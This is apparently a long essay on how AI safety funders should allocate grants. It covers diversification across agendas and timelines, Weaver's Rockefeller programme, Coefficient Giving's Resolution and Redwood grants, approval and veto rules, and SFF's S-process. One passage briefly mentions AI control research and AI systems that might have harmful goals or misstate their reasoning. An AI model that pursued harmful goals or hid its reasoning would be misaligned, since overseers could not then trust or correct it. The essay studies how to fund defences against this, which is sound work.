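Karnofsky doubted that different moral values can always be compared in common units, so he also gave an argument that doesn't need them. People with different values who didn't yet know which of them would be rich might well agree that whoever ends up with most of the money should support the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. By his estimate, the rich person would achieve only about half as much for their own cause, while the others' causes would gain far more than that.

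He had practical reasons too. A funder that keeps staff in several causes can expand quickly in one of them if it changes its mind. Open Philanthropy's later history supports this. Coefficient Giving says that staff who had worked on AI and biosecurity for many years helped prepare it for its present expansion, but that a shortage of staff still limits its impact.

Karnofsky did not think worldview diversification made sense for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000, because such a donor wouldn't reach the point of diminishing returns. He also thought it unsuitable for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

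Coefficient still works roughly this way. Berger wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that it tries to measure grants within an area in shared units so it can fund the best ones. It divides its budget between areas as different as animal welfare and global catastrophes based more on how much weight it gives each worldview.

This protects Coefficient against being wrong about AI as a cause, but its whole AI budget could still depend on one theory of how to make AI safe. Coefficient also needs a new estimate of where returns fall off, because its AI funding is expanding so fast. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a cause like AI risk, and that returns would fall sharply if a funder gave much more. Coefficient now commits many times as much, though the field has grown enormously and so can use more money well.

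### Why everyone shouldn't choose the best agenda

Researchers who each choose the most promising approach can leave their field worse off. Philosophers of science call the problem of distributing researchers among approaches the "division of cognitive labour".

Suppose there are two approaches to a problem. Approach A has a 60 percent chance of being workable and approach B has a 40 percent chance, independently of A. If an approach is workable, each team using it has a 30 percent chance of solving the problem. A team that thinks only about its own chances will choose A, where it succeeds 18 percent of the time, over B, where it succeeds 12 percent. If ten teams all choose A, at least one solves the problem 58 percent of the time. If six work on A and four on B, that rises to 67 percent.

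The desire for credit can partly correct this. When ten teams work on A, each has only about a 6 percent chance of succeeding first, so a team that wants the credit might do better working alone on B. But the team also needs a grant, and it will struggle to get one for B if the main funder prefers A. This problem is serious in AI safety because one funder supplies most of the money. That funder is also well placed to solve it, because it can see much of the field and pay some teams to work on B.

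In the same example, a small donor should fund B if the large funder has already put ten teams on A. An eleventh team on A would raise the chance of a solution by half a percentage point. A first team on B would raise it by five points, ten times as much, even though the donor thinks B is less likely to work. The donor doesn't need to diversify its own grants, because putting everything into B makes the whole field more diverse.

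This result depends on the numbers. If B had only a 4 percent chance of being workable, the first team on B would add no more than the eleventh on A. Small donors should look for agendas that are both neglected and reasonably promising.

### Trying an agenda before judging it

A funder that can learn along the way, rather than choosing everything at the start, has another reason to spread its money. Statisticians study this as the bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has to choose between playing the machine that has paid best so far and trying others that might pay more.

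A hypothetical funder has 100 grants to make. Grants for a familiar research agenda succeed 5 percent of the time. A new agenda is equally likely to have a success rate of zero or 8 percent, so its average is 4 percent. If the funder always picks the agenda with the higher average, it will never try the new one and can expect 5 successes.

Suppose the funder instead makes its first 20 grants in the new agenda. If any of them succeeds, the funder stays there. Otherwise, it returns to the familiar agenda. It can expect about 5.8 successes with this approach. On average it loses a little during the test, but it gains much more in the 41 percent of cases where a test grant succeeds.

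This gain depends on getting results in time to act on them. If the funder learns how the 20 grants turned out only after making the other 80, it can expect 4.8 successes, which is worse than never exploring. Having fewer grants left to make also reduces the gain. With only 25 left, the 20-grant test would cut expected successes from 1.25 to 1.11, although a five-grant test would still raise them slightly. AI safety funders often wait years for even indirect signs of success, and some think powerful AI may arrive within a few years. These funders should put more of their exploration money into projects that can produce some evidence quickly.

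A funder can also give up too soon. Even if the new agenda is the better one, there is a 66 percent chance that five grants in it will all fail. A funder that overrates an agenda keeps funding it and eventually learns from the failures, but a funder that wrongly abandons one stops getting the evidence that would correct its mistake. A whole field can make this error if every funder sees the same early failures and draws the same conclusion.

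One remedy is for some funders to persist with an unfashionable agenda for a while. Philosophers of science call this transient diversity. A field should pursue several approaches until it has enough evidence to choose, and then concentrate on the best. Persistence is useful only while evidence is scarce. Once 60 grants have failed, the chance that a good agenda would have done so badly is below 1 percent, and anyone who continues is probably wasting money.

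### Warren Weaver's concentrated bet

The best-known example in favor of concentrating grants is Warren Weaver, a mathematician who took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. He put about 80 percent of the division's budget into molecular biology for roughly two decades, according to FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research and development. He believed the tools of physics and chemistry could transform biology, and that his money would "lose significance through scattering" if he funded good scientists in every field.

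In the first five years of Weaver's molecular biology program at Rockefeller, many key experiments failed or barely worked. Yet by 1965, scientists had won 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology, and 15 of the winners had received Rockefeller money, on average about two decades before the prize. After funding molecular biology, Weaver moved most of his budget to crop research that contributed to the Green Revolution. FreakTakes treats this as evidence that he wasn't just lucky.

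Concentrating money can have benefits that the first column of the arithmetic leaves out. Weaver was trying to create a field, which needs instruments, trained people and colleagues who can use each other's results, and successes in these areas build on one another. He also persisted through early failures that might have led a more cautious funder to leave.

But Weaver spread his money widely within his chosen field. *The management of science* (Kohler, 1976) reports from the foundation's archives that Weaver had selected 39 projects by the end of 1934: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, 7 in hormones and nutrition, and 6 in genetics. A typical grant was about $6,700 a year for three years. Weaver didn't use the name "molecular biology" until 1938. The subjects he funded could easily have failed for different reasons, so his bet was broad by the standards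 of an AI safety funder choosing among agendas.

Weaver didn't choose all of this focus, either. His first plan, in 1932, also included earth science, psychology and other subjects. The foundation's president cut most of them, and the trustees stopped the work on earth science in 1934, when the Depression had reduced the foundation's income. Kohler thinks this pressure helped Weaver by removing distractions. But the famous strategy was partly a response to a shortage of money, and large AI safety funders now face the opposite situation.

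The Nobel count is weaker evidence of Weaver's skill than it looks. Private foundations were the main source of money for biological research in America and allied countries until 1945 (García Deister, 2011, *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*), so many capable biologists of that generation would have received Rockefeller money whatever his strategy was. To judge his skill, we would need to know how many of the scientists he funded achieved little, and how often good scientists he rejected went on to win prizes.

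Historians also disagree about what the money caused. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation sped up the use of physical techniques in biology, but that its contribution to the rise of molecular biology as a discipline was more apparent than real. Four historians published replies. García Deister agrees with Abir-Am and extends her criticism. If Abir-Am and García Deister are right, some of Weaver's fifteen laureates would have done much the same work without him.

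The largest problem is that people study Weaver because he succeeded. The same selection weakens Karnofsky's historical examples of hits. If a hundred funders concentrated their money and only five created important fields, we would hear mostly about the five. Weaver's second success makes luck a less likely explanation, but his two programmes weren't independent, since the crop research drew on the biology he had already funded. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he planned the move to agriculture as government and industry began to fund biology on a larger scale. His record is a good reason to admire his judgement, including about when to stop, but it doesn't show that most funders would do better by concentrating their money.

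Weaver's success has obscured a risk that critics saw at the time. Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute, warned that a foundation with a plan like Weaver's would draw scientists into its favourite subjects because they wanted grants. Coefficient has at least as much power over AI safety researchers as Weaver's foundation had over scientists. When Coefficient concentrates its grants on a few areas, other researchers may move into those areas to get funding, which would make the field less diverse than Coefficient's own portfolio suggests.

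FreakTakes suggests that AI's new philanthropists could fund several people like Weaver at once, each with one field and the freedom to persist with it. The most useful lesson from his career is probably that a large funder can spread its money across several concentrated programmes, so that each is big enough to succeed and no single mistake ruins them all.

### What AI safety funders can spread across

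An AI safety funder can diversify by research agenda, theory of impact (the steps by which a project is supposed to reduce risk), country, evaluator and timeline. Each form of diversification protects against a different kind of mistake.

The British government's Alignment Project spreads its money widely. Its first round funded 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. With £27 million, it could give each project at most £450,000 on average. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, which contributed money, told Computer Weekly that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

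When a funder spreads its money, the number of research agendas matters more than the number of countries. Researchers in eight countries are unlikely to all lose their funding or visas at the same time, and one of them may influence a government that the others can't reach. But spreading money across countries doesn't protect a funder against a mistaken idea about alignment. Sixty teams that all assume AI models will state their real reasoning when asked could all fail if that assumption is wrong, wherever they work.

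Diversifying by agenda leaves another shared risk, which is that nobody will use the results. Suppose AI companies have only a 40 percent chance of adopting safety methods from outside researchers. Then a portfolio that depends on those companies has at least a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing, even if every agenda succeeds. If the funder also supports work that governments could use, and governments have an independent 40 percent chance of acting on it, the chance that nobody uses any of the work falls to 36 percent. A funder that already supports several technical agendas may gain more by funding work that a second group could use than by adding another agenda.

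Grants chosen by the same person also share that person's errors. A funder could have two people with different views choose its grants, but this helps only if they decide separately.

A funder can check how widely its money is spread by writing down, for each grant, the assumption that would make the grant worthless if false, and then adding up the money that depends on each assumption. A portfolio of 80 grants may depend on only three or four assumptions.

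### Hedging across timelines

Timelines, or forecasts of when AI will become powerful enough to transform the world, affect which grants are worth making. A programme that trains doctoral students may produce its first independent researchers in five or six years, which is too late if transformative AI arrives in three. An emergency plan for the next two years will be out of date if transformative AI takes twenty years to arrive.

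In 2025, Coefficient Giving set up a separate team under Claire Zabel to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams each cover a subject and "hedge across different possible timelines". A separate team is useful because a grantmaker with a mixed portfolio can easily find a reason to choose the familiar long-term project, whereas Zabel's team has to make the best case it can for short-term projects.

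Hedging across timelines has one advantage over hedging across agendas. Every agenda a funder chooses may prove fruitless, but AI will either arrive soon or not. A funder that prepares for both cases will therefore have funded some work suited to the actual timeline, even if those projects still fail.

A funder has reason to give more money now to work that assumes short timelines than their probability alone would suggest. If AI arrives soon, current grants are almost the only ones that will count, whereas if it arrives late, there will be many more years in which to make grants, and probably more donors. The main exception is long-term projects such as training programmes, which have to start early to be useful at all.

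The later money isn't guaranteed. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that a possible further $40 billion a year depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. Those listings are more likely to go well if AI keeps advancing quickly, so the new money may arrive when the need is greatest. But if the stock market crashed while AI kept improving, funders would have less money and no extra time, and spreading their grants widely wouldn't help.

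### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient's clearest concentrated bet is its $160 million grant to Resolution. Resolution began in June 2026 and announced the grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's total of about $36 million, converted at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution.

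The case for concentrating money is strongest when a project achieves little below a certain size. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says the grant will bring rigorous alignment research closer to an even footing with the leading AI companies. Resolution combines theory with automated research, in which AI systems do some of the work, and argues that this takes a large organisation with a lot of computing power. If so, Coefficient couldn't buy the same thing with 60 small grants.

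Like Weaver's programme, Resolution spreads its money more widely than it appears to. A job advertisement in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* said Resolution's new operations chief would help divide money among "a portfolio of research bets" and maintain a culture that celebrates negative results. Resolution will also regrant a small part of the money to other alignment researchers and to services the field shares.

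These bets still have a lot in common. The same leaders choose them, and several presumably depend on AI systems being able to do good alignment research quickly, which Resolution treats as an open question. The regrants add less independence than grants from another funder would, because Resolution picks the recipients.

Resolution's formation also reduced the number of separate groups in the field. Its founders came from Timaeus, a research organisation that has since merged into Resolution, and from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute. That team had run the Alignment Project. So the field's most widely spread alignment programme and its most concentrated grant have both relied on some of the same people's judgement, and a mistake in how they think about alignment could affect both.

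The grant's one built-in limit is that Coefficient committed $108 million at the start and made the other $52 million conditional on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. This protects Coefficient if Resolution fails to grow, but offers less protection if its research agenda is unproductive, because an organisation can hire excellent people and use a lot of computing power while pursuing an idea that doesn't work.

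This is a modest bet compared with Weaver's 80 percent, though, because the whole grant is less than 16 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient's staff also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which is known for its work on AI control. Control researchers look for ways to prevent an AI system from doing serious damage even if it has harmful goals, so their work becomes more valuable if alignment researchers fail. Funding both organisations therefore hedges against alignment research failing, but it offers much less protection if AI companies ignore outside researchers, because both organisations need the companies to use what they find.

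## Who should be able to approve or block a grant?

A funder that relies on one person's judgement is exposed to that person's mistakes in every grant. Requiring a second person to agree will prevent some of those mistakes, but it will also block some of the unusual projects that hits-based giving depends on. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the second person knows and how much damage a bad grant can do.

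### Formal and real authority

The person who approves a grant often isn't the one who chose it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In the paper's economic model, a boss can always overrule her subordinate. But he has real authority when she knows little about the options and his goals are reasonably close to hers, because she then does best to accept his proposal. If she chose for herself, she could easily pick something worse.

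Coefficient Giving's grants involve several relationships of this kind. The donors' foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, and it has formal authority over the grants it pays for but almost never refuses one. Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient, recalls in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that for a long time she didn't feel the urgency of AI safety as fully as the people working on it. She and her husband funded it anyway, relying on the judgement of people they trusted.

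An approver who rarely rejects a grant may still have power, though. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates may hold back projects they expect the boss to reject. If an investigator knows that her manager dislikes advocacy grants, she may never propose one, and their disagreement won't appear in the records.

Checking can backfire in their model, because an investigator who expects to be overruled has less reason to search hard for good projects. Suppose an approver's own choice would be worth 100 to her if she were fully informed, and the investigator's favourite is worth 70 to her on average. If she never checks, the investigator always finds a project and she gets 70. Now suppose that each percentage point she adds to her chance of being informed takes a point off the investigator's chance of finding anything. If she is informed 20 percent of the time, she gets 64.8 on average (20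 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 70), which is worse than never checking. She has to be informed more than 57 percent of the time before checking leaves her better off, even if it takes none of her time. Real investigators are probably less easily discouraged, in which case that threshold would be lower.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that a boss should delegate decisions that matter relatively little to her, that she knows little about, or that she can trust the subordinate to make. She should keep the ones she understands well. Real authority also shifts to the subordinate when she is overloaded or the decision is urgent, even if she doesn't want it to. AI safety funders have both problems, since they are short of staff and some of them think powerful AI is only a few years away. A senior approver with ten urgent grants to review will approve some that she would have rejected with more time.

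### Projects, people and processes

In 2017, Karnofsky and Tuna still approved Open Philanthropy's grants themselves, although their staff usually knew far more about the fields involved. *Projects, People and Processes* (Karnofsky, 2017) describes three ways for donors in that position to delegate.

A donor who delegates by project has staff look for opportunities but judges each one herself. Karnofsky thought the main danger was that staff would recommend grants they could easily justify instead of the ones they thought best, which wastes their expertise. A donor who delegates by person finds people she trusts and largely defers to them. Success then depends on choosing the right people, and Karnofsky knew of no quick, reliable way to do that. People with this much freedom may also favour their friends.

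A donor can also delegate decisions to a process that sets fixed criteria and combines several reviewers' scores, as America's National Institutes of Health often does. This makes favouritism harder, but applicants learn to write proposals that score well, and averaging many opinions makes unusual choices less likely. Karnofsky thought such processes suited funders who want to minimise risk, such as governments. For hits-based giving, he preferred to rely on people and to examine their projects mainly to find out whether they deserved his trust.

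He and Tuna were experimenting with what he called a "50/40/10" rule. If a programme officer (a staff member who recommends grants in one field) had a portfolio of $100 million, they wanted to understand and be excited about at least $50 million of it. For another $40 million, they wanted to see how someone with more context might find the grants very exciting. They would defer entirely on the last $10 million, even if they saw no case for it, as long as the possible harm was manageable.

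This is a sensible way to combine checking with trust, but the half that the donors understand contains the grants that are easiest to explain, so it isn't a random sample. An officer could choose ordinary grants well and strange ones badly, and the donors would keep trusting her with both. They could partly fix this by studying a few randomly chosen hard-to-explain grants in depth each year.

The rule also depends on how much the people at the top can read. Two people could hardly understand half of Coefficient's AI safety portfolio at its current size, so managers who know the field have to do most of the checking.

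### Two reviewers, two rules

Under any approval rule, an organisation will reject some good projects and accept some bad ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared these errors in two kinds of organisation: hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, and polyarchies, where any of several decision-makers can approve it.

Suppose two reviewers work independently, and each approves 70 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones. If both must approve, 49 percent of good projects pass (0.7 × 0.7) and 9 percent of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). If one approval is enough, a project is blocked only when both reviewers reject it, so 91 percent of good projects pass (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) and 51 percent of bad ones (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

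To compare the rules, we also need to know how common good projects are and what good and bad projects are worth. In the table below, 10 out of 100 proposals are good, and each good one is worth 20 if funded. The last two columns show the total value of the approved grants.

| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Value if a bad grant costs 1 | Value if a bad grant costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
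| Both must agree | 49% | 9% | 90 | 58 |
| One reviewer decides alone | 70% | 30% | 113 | 5 |
| Either is enough | 91% | 51% | 136 | −48 |
| Two of three must agree | 78% | 22% | 137 | 60 |

The lenient two-reviewer rule is much better than the strict one if a bad grant counts as a loss of 1, but much worse if it counts as a loss of 5. Switching from the strict rule to the lenient one adds 4.2 good grants and 37.8 bad ones, or nine bad grants for each good one. Since a good grant is worth 20, the switch is worthwhile only if the loss from a bad grant is less than 20 ÷ 9, or about 2.2.

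The lenient rule may well be right when the only loss from a failed research grant is its budget. But if a bad grant can speed up a dangerous technology or discredit a promising approach, the harm could easily be far above the break-even point. The same funder can therefore have good reason to use different rules for different grants.

Requiring approval from two of three reviewers works better than any other rule in the table when the loss from a bad grant is between about 1 and 5, but it takes more work. For 100 proposals, the three-person rule takes 242 readings, compared with 166 under the lenient rule and 134 under the strict rule, where the second reviewer reads only what the first approved. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) derives the best size for a committee, and how much agreement it should require, by weighing the value of more evaluation against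 its cost.

The strict rule also looks better when money is short. About 38 percent of the grants it approves are good, compared with 17 percent under the lenient rule. A funder who can afford only 13 grants would get about five good ones under the strict rule and two under the lenient one. At Coefficient, the main limit is staff time rather than money, so a lenient rule is easier to justify there.

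Both two-reviewer rules depend on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If the reviewers always agree, either rule gives the same result as a single reviewer, and the funder gains nothing by paying for the second. This is a real risk in AI safety, where reviewers often have the same friends and read the same things.

### Do champion rules find the outliers?

Under a champion rule, one evaluator's strong support is enough to fund a project. It resembles the lenient rule in the table, except that the evaluator has to be enthusiastic.

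Venture capitalists often invest this way. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 55 of the largest firms that invest in American start-ups, and 35 replied. At the earliest, or "seed", stage, 60 percent let a single partner go ahead regardless of what the others think. Another 30 percent let a partner go ahead unless someone vetoes the deal. At the next stage, only 20 percent use a champion rule, and more firms require a majority or a consensus. Most of the firms invest at every stage, so the change has more to do with the investments than with the culture of particular firms.

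Their explanation is that each partner sees a different part of a project. Suppose three partners judge the team, the product and the market, and a start-up's value is the sum of their scores. If each partner votes yes only for a score above 5, a majority will approve a start-up that scores 6, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and reject one that scores 100, 3 and 3, for a total of 106. When extreme scores are possible, the best start-ups usually get most of their value from a single huge strength that most partners don't see. When scores follow a bell curve, the best start-ups tend to be good in every respect, so a majority vote works better.

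In a numerical example by Malenko and colleagues, a fund with five partners and 25 investments had a 55.7 percent chance of at least one tenfold return under a champion rule, 20.2 percent under a majority rule and 15 percent if all the partners had to agree. But the model behind these figures assumes extreme scores. The survey shows what successful firms do, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of results. In *Catching outliers*, the version by Malenko, Nanda and colleagues later accepted by *The Journal of Finance*, firms say they use the champion rule because it helps them "catch outliers".

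*How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) provides a more direct test, with records from a large American start-up accelerator. It takes over 18,500 judges' scores for more than 7,000 start-ups and calculates how the fund would have performed under different decision rules. Consensus rules were better on average at detecting good start-ups. Champion rules gave much more variable results but may have been better at finding extreme successes. This fits the theory, but the benefit of champion rules is uncertain, while their worse average performance is fairly clear.

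Fitzgerald and Ray also found that judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or schooling scored the start-up 8 to 11 percent higher at the first stage than other judges did, and that their scores predicted its performance less well. This is a concern if champions decide alone, because the bias was mostly confined to judges working alone. It weakened when judges interviewed founders together and discussed them before scoring. Discussion makes judgements less independent, which is a loss in the arithmetic above, but in this case the judgements improved.

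Malenko and colleagues' model has a similar limit. If partners gain personally from pet projects, they champion too many bad ones, and majority rule becomes the better choice. AI safety grantmakers often know applicants socially, so they should be careful about borrowing a rule that works best when champions have nothing to gain.

The closest evidence from research funding comes from ARPA-E, an American government agency that funds energy technology. Its programme directors ask outside experts to score proposals but don't have to follow the scores. The agency's head formally selects the projects and nearly always accepts the directors' recommendations. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. About half of the completed projects had scores too low to win funding under a conventional ranking.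 Programme directors favoured proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even when another reviewer gave a low score.

On average, the low-scoring projects did as well as the others on publications, patents and signs of commercial progress, so the directors' freedom did no obvious short-term harm. But the comparison covers only 165 completed projects and a few years of results. It also leaves out the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected, so we don't know whether those would have done better. Equal performance is also what we would see if neither the reviewers nor the directors could predict which projects would succeed.

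ARPA-E also has safeguards that a foundation would have to copy deliberately. Directors serve three-year terms, so they have little reason to build a career on safe choices. By law, they must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). A director who championed a project is therefore responsible for admitting that it has failed.

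Changing the rule may also change how people vote. The venture firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson thought it was missing good companies, so it began to let one yes vote trigger an investment. Its partners then became much less willing to vote yes, and the rule didn't have the effect the firm wanted. Piezunka and Schilke describe this case in *The Dual Function of Organizational Structure* and report an experiment in which people playing venture partners also supported fewer investments when fewer votes were needed.

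Some of this caution is useful. Suppose the two reviewers in the table respond to the lenient rule by approving only 60 percent of good projects and 20 percent of bad ones. The lenient rule then passes 84 percent of good projects and 36 percent of bad ones. If each bad grant has a value of −5, the total value rises from −48 to 6, though the strict rule still does far better.

### The unilateralist's curse

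When many people can each approve a project on their own, one person's mistake is enough to fund a bad one. If 20 people each have an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking a harmful project is good, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will fund it (1 − 0.95²⁰). The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

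The harmful project in this example can get funded even if nobody is reckless or selfish, because the funder who acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate. This problem is closely related to the optimizer's curse. The chance that the project gets funded rises with the number of possible funders, from 23 percent with five to 92 percent with 50.

AI safety has many separate sources of money, including individual regrantors, and a refusal by one doesn't bind the others. As new donors join, a harmful project has more chances to get funded.

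Requiring even one more supporter helps a lot. The table shows how often a project gets funded if 20 people consider it independently.

| Supporters needed | Harmful project (5% support it) | Good project with some appeal (30% support it) | Good project that few recognise (5% support it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 64% | over 99% | 64% |
| Two | 26% | 99% | 26% |
| Three | 8% | 96% | 8% |

Requiring two supporters rarely blocks a good project that appeals to 30 percent of funders. But it can block a good project that only 5 percent recognise, along with harmful projects that have equally little support, and a champion rule is meant to save such good projects. A funder therefore has to judge separately how bad it would be if a project went wrong, because the number of supporters doesn't show this.

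The curse is weaker if funders tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 always make the same judgment, the harmful project's chance of being funded falls from 64 percent to 5 percent. AI safety funders share enough donors and advisers that the true figure is probably between the two. But shared mistakes also reduce the protection from requiring a second supporter.

A funder who knows about the unilateralist's curse can guard against it without any new rule. Before funding a project that could do harm, she can ask how many others could have funded it and why they didn't. If they lacked money or never saw the proposal, their not funding it is only weak evidence that the project is dangerous. If several of them studied the project and thought it dangerous, she should need much stronger reasons to go ahead than if she were the only possible funder.

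### Vetoes, consultation and stricter rules for risky grants

A veto is a stronger remedy, but it can block good projects. If 20 people can each block a project and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, a good project gets blocked 64 percent of the time. If the accelerator that Fitzgerald and Ray studied had screened applicants by their lowest score, almost half of the start-ups it eventually chose might not have reached a first interview.

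Vetoes work better when only a few people hold them. Suppose any one of three people can block a grant, and each independently blocks 5 percent of harmless grants and 50 percent of harmful ones. Together they block 14 percent of harmless grants and 88 percent of harmful ones. If a harmful grant does 20 times as much harm as the average harmless grant does good, these vetoes are worth having when more than about one proposal in 120 is harmful. If the harm only equals the good, more than one in seven must be harmful. Funders therefore have good reason to use vetoes for work that could do serious damage, but not for grants whose worst outcome is wasted money.

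A funder can also consult other people without letting them block the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did this in 2026 when it asked outside groups about disputed grants. Consultation reveals warnings that a grantmaker may have missed, and one nervous adviser can't stop a good project. But the grantmaker can still ignore the warnings. To reduce that risk, the funder could require her to write down the strongest objection and her answer before she approves the grant.

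People may also speak more freely when they don't fear a veto. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose goals differ from the boss's shares less information if the boss can use it to overrule him. An investigator might tell an adviser about a project's weaknesses but leave them out of a memo to someone who could block the grant.

In some organisations, staff can start work without approval, and their boss can stop it later if it goes badly. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Stopping a project that has already started is disruptive, so the boss does it only when she finds a serious problem. This arrangement suits most research grants, since a funder can end a project that is merely unproductive. It doesn't suit grants whose harm can't be undone. If a project publishes instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, cancelling the next payment won't undo the harm.

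The best arrangement is probably a champion rule for grants whose worst plausible result is wasted money, and a stricter rule for grants that could do lasting harm. Karnofsky's 50/40/10 rule included a version of this distinction, since he would defer blindly only when the possible harm was manageable.

Deciding which grants are risky is the difficult part. An enthusiastic investigator is the least likely to notice that her own project is dangerous, so anyone on the staff should be able to send a grant to the stricter process. Grant size is a poor guide, since a $50,000 project can release dangerous information as easily as a $5 million one. But a definition of risk broad enough to include every disputed grant would slow down a lot of good work, because disputed grants are common in AI safety.

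### Coefficient's single sign-off

Coefficient Giving now requires only one sign-off besides the investigator's on a typical grant, because it wanted to bring decisions closer to the grantmakers with the most context. It also removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar, the minimum expected value per dollar it requires of a grant.

On paper, this is the strict rule for two reviewers, since both have to agree. With the earlier figures, going from three required approvals to two would raise the share of good projects approved from 34 to 49 percent, and the share of bad ones from 3 to 9 percent. This is an improvement if the loss from a bad grant is less than about 5, a quarter of the value of a good one. Coefficient is probably right to make the change for most research grants.

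But the second approval is only useful if the approver forms her own view. She starts from a case that the investigator wrote, often under time pressure and in a field he knows better. If she simply trusts him, the funder is back to one reviewer, who approves 70 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones. Coefficient could test for this by having some approvers speak to an outside critic of the project before they read the investigator's case.

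An approval requirement is also weaker when the investigator can choose the approver. Suppose an investigator can take a proposal to three senior colleagues in turn until one approves it. The chance that a bad project he likes is approved then rises from 30 to 66 percent, and the share of all bad projects that get funded rises from 9 to 20 percent. A funder can prevent this by assigning the approver in advance and recording earlier refusals.

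The announcement describes the rule for a typical grant but no separate rule for grants that might do harm, though Coefficient may have one internally. A second independent approver would be most valuable for those grants. Very large grants may also deserve more attention from senior leaders, because Aghion and Tirole's case for delegation is weakest when a decision matters a great deal to the boss. Most of Coefficient's grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from this calendar year, so its leaders now have more of these decisions to make and less time for each.

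## How can donors delegate to people who disagree?

Most of the people who approve a Coefficient grant work for the same organisation. Jaan Tallinn, whose money started the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), prefers to rely on outsiders who disagree with each other. If a dozen of them had to agree on every grant, they would mostly fund projects that nobody objected to. SFF's S-process (the S stands for "simulation") instead lets each of them direct part of Tallinn's money, while taking account of what the others fund.

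### How the S-process works

Tallinn first picks a group of evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. For each applicant, a recommender writes a marginal value function, which is an estimate of how much good each additional dollar would do. For example, the first $50,000 might keep a small group's only researcher employed, while the next $50,000 might pay for an office the group could do without. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their functions as they learn more.

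Tallinn writes the same kind of function for the recommenders. He might think it very valuable to let one of them direct a first million dollars, but much less valuable to let her direct a second. Software then simulates where the money would go under many ways of dividing it among the recommenders, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts. He can also fund anything else he learns about along the way, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

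The software allocates the money in turns. On each turn, one recommender's next $1,000 goes to the applicant where she thinks it will do the most good, given what everyone has contributed so far. This description comes from *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* by Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), a writer on AI who was a recommender in 2021 and 2024.

Suppose a donor has $200,000 and lets two recommenders, Ana and Ben, direct half each. They take turns giving $50,000, and no applicant can use more than $100,000. The table shows how much good each recommender thinks each $50,000 would do.

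| Applicant | Ana, first $50k | Ana, second $50k | Ben, first $50k | Ben, second $50k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Training course | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Policy institute | 0 | 0 | 9 | 7 |

Ana spends both of her turns on the theory group, and Ben spends both of his on the policy institute. The training course gets nothing, although it is the only applicant they both like. If the donor had averaged their scores and funded the applicants with the highest averages, the course would have received $100,000 and the other two $50,000 each.

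Ana and Ben would both prefer the allocation based on averages. It is worth 21 by Ana's scores and 20 by Ben's, compared with 18 and 16 for the S-process allocation. Each would gain if both moved $50,000 from their favourite to the course, but neither would gain by doing so alone.

They might notice this during their discussions and strike a bargain. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz suggested a more reliable remedy, starting with the projects that most recommenders would fund if each controlled the whole budget. Ana and Ben would both fund the course in that case, so it would get its $100,000 first, and they would then give $50,000 each to their favourites.

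Averaging also has a serious problem, because it only works if everyone scores on the same scale. If Ana multiplied her scores for the theory group by ten, the averages would give $100,000 each to the theory group and the course, and Ben's favourite would get nothing. The S-process allocation wouldn't change, because the software compares Ana's scores only with each other. This is a big advantage when recommenders disagree about what matters, since they then have no common scale.

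Averaging also works against unusual projects when the group is large. If one of twelve recommenders scores a project at 10 and the others score it at 0, its average is 0.8, and it ranks below a project that all twelve score at 1. Under the S-process, the one recommender who supports the project can fund it alone. The S-process works much like a champion rule, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund designed it to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about.

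The donor's opinion of the recommenders also affects the grants. If the donor in the example trusted Ana with $150,000 and Ben with $50,000, Ana would fully fund the theory group and give her remaining $50,000 to the course. Ben could give the policy institute only half of what it could use.

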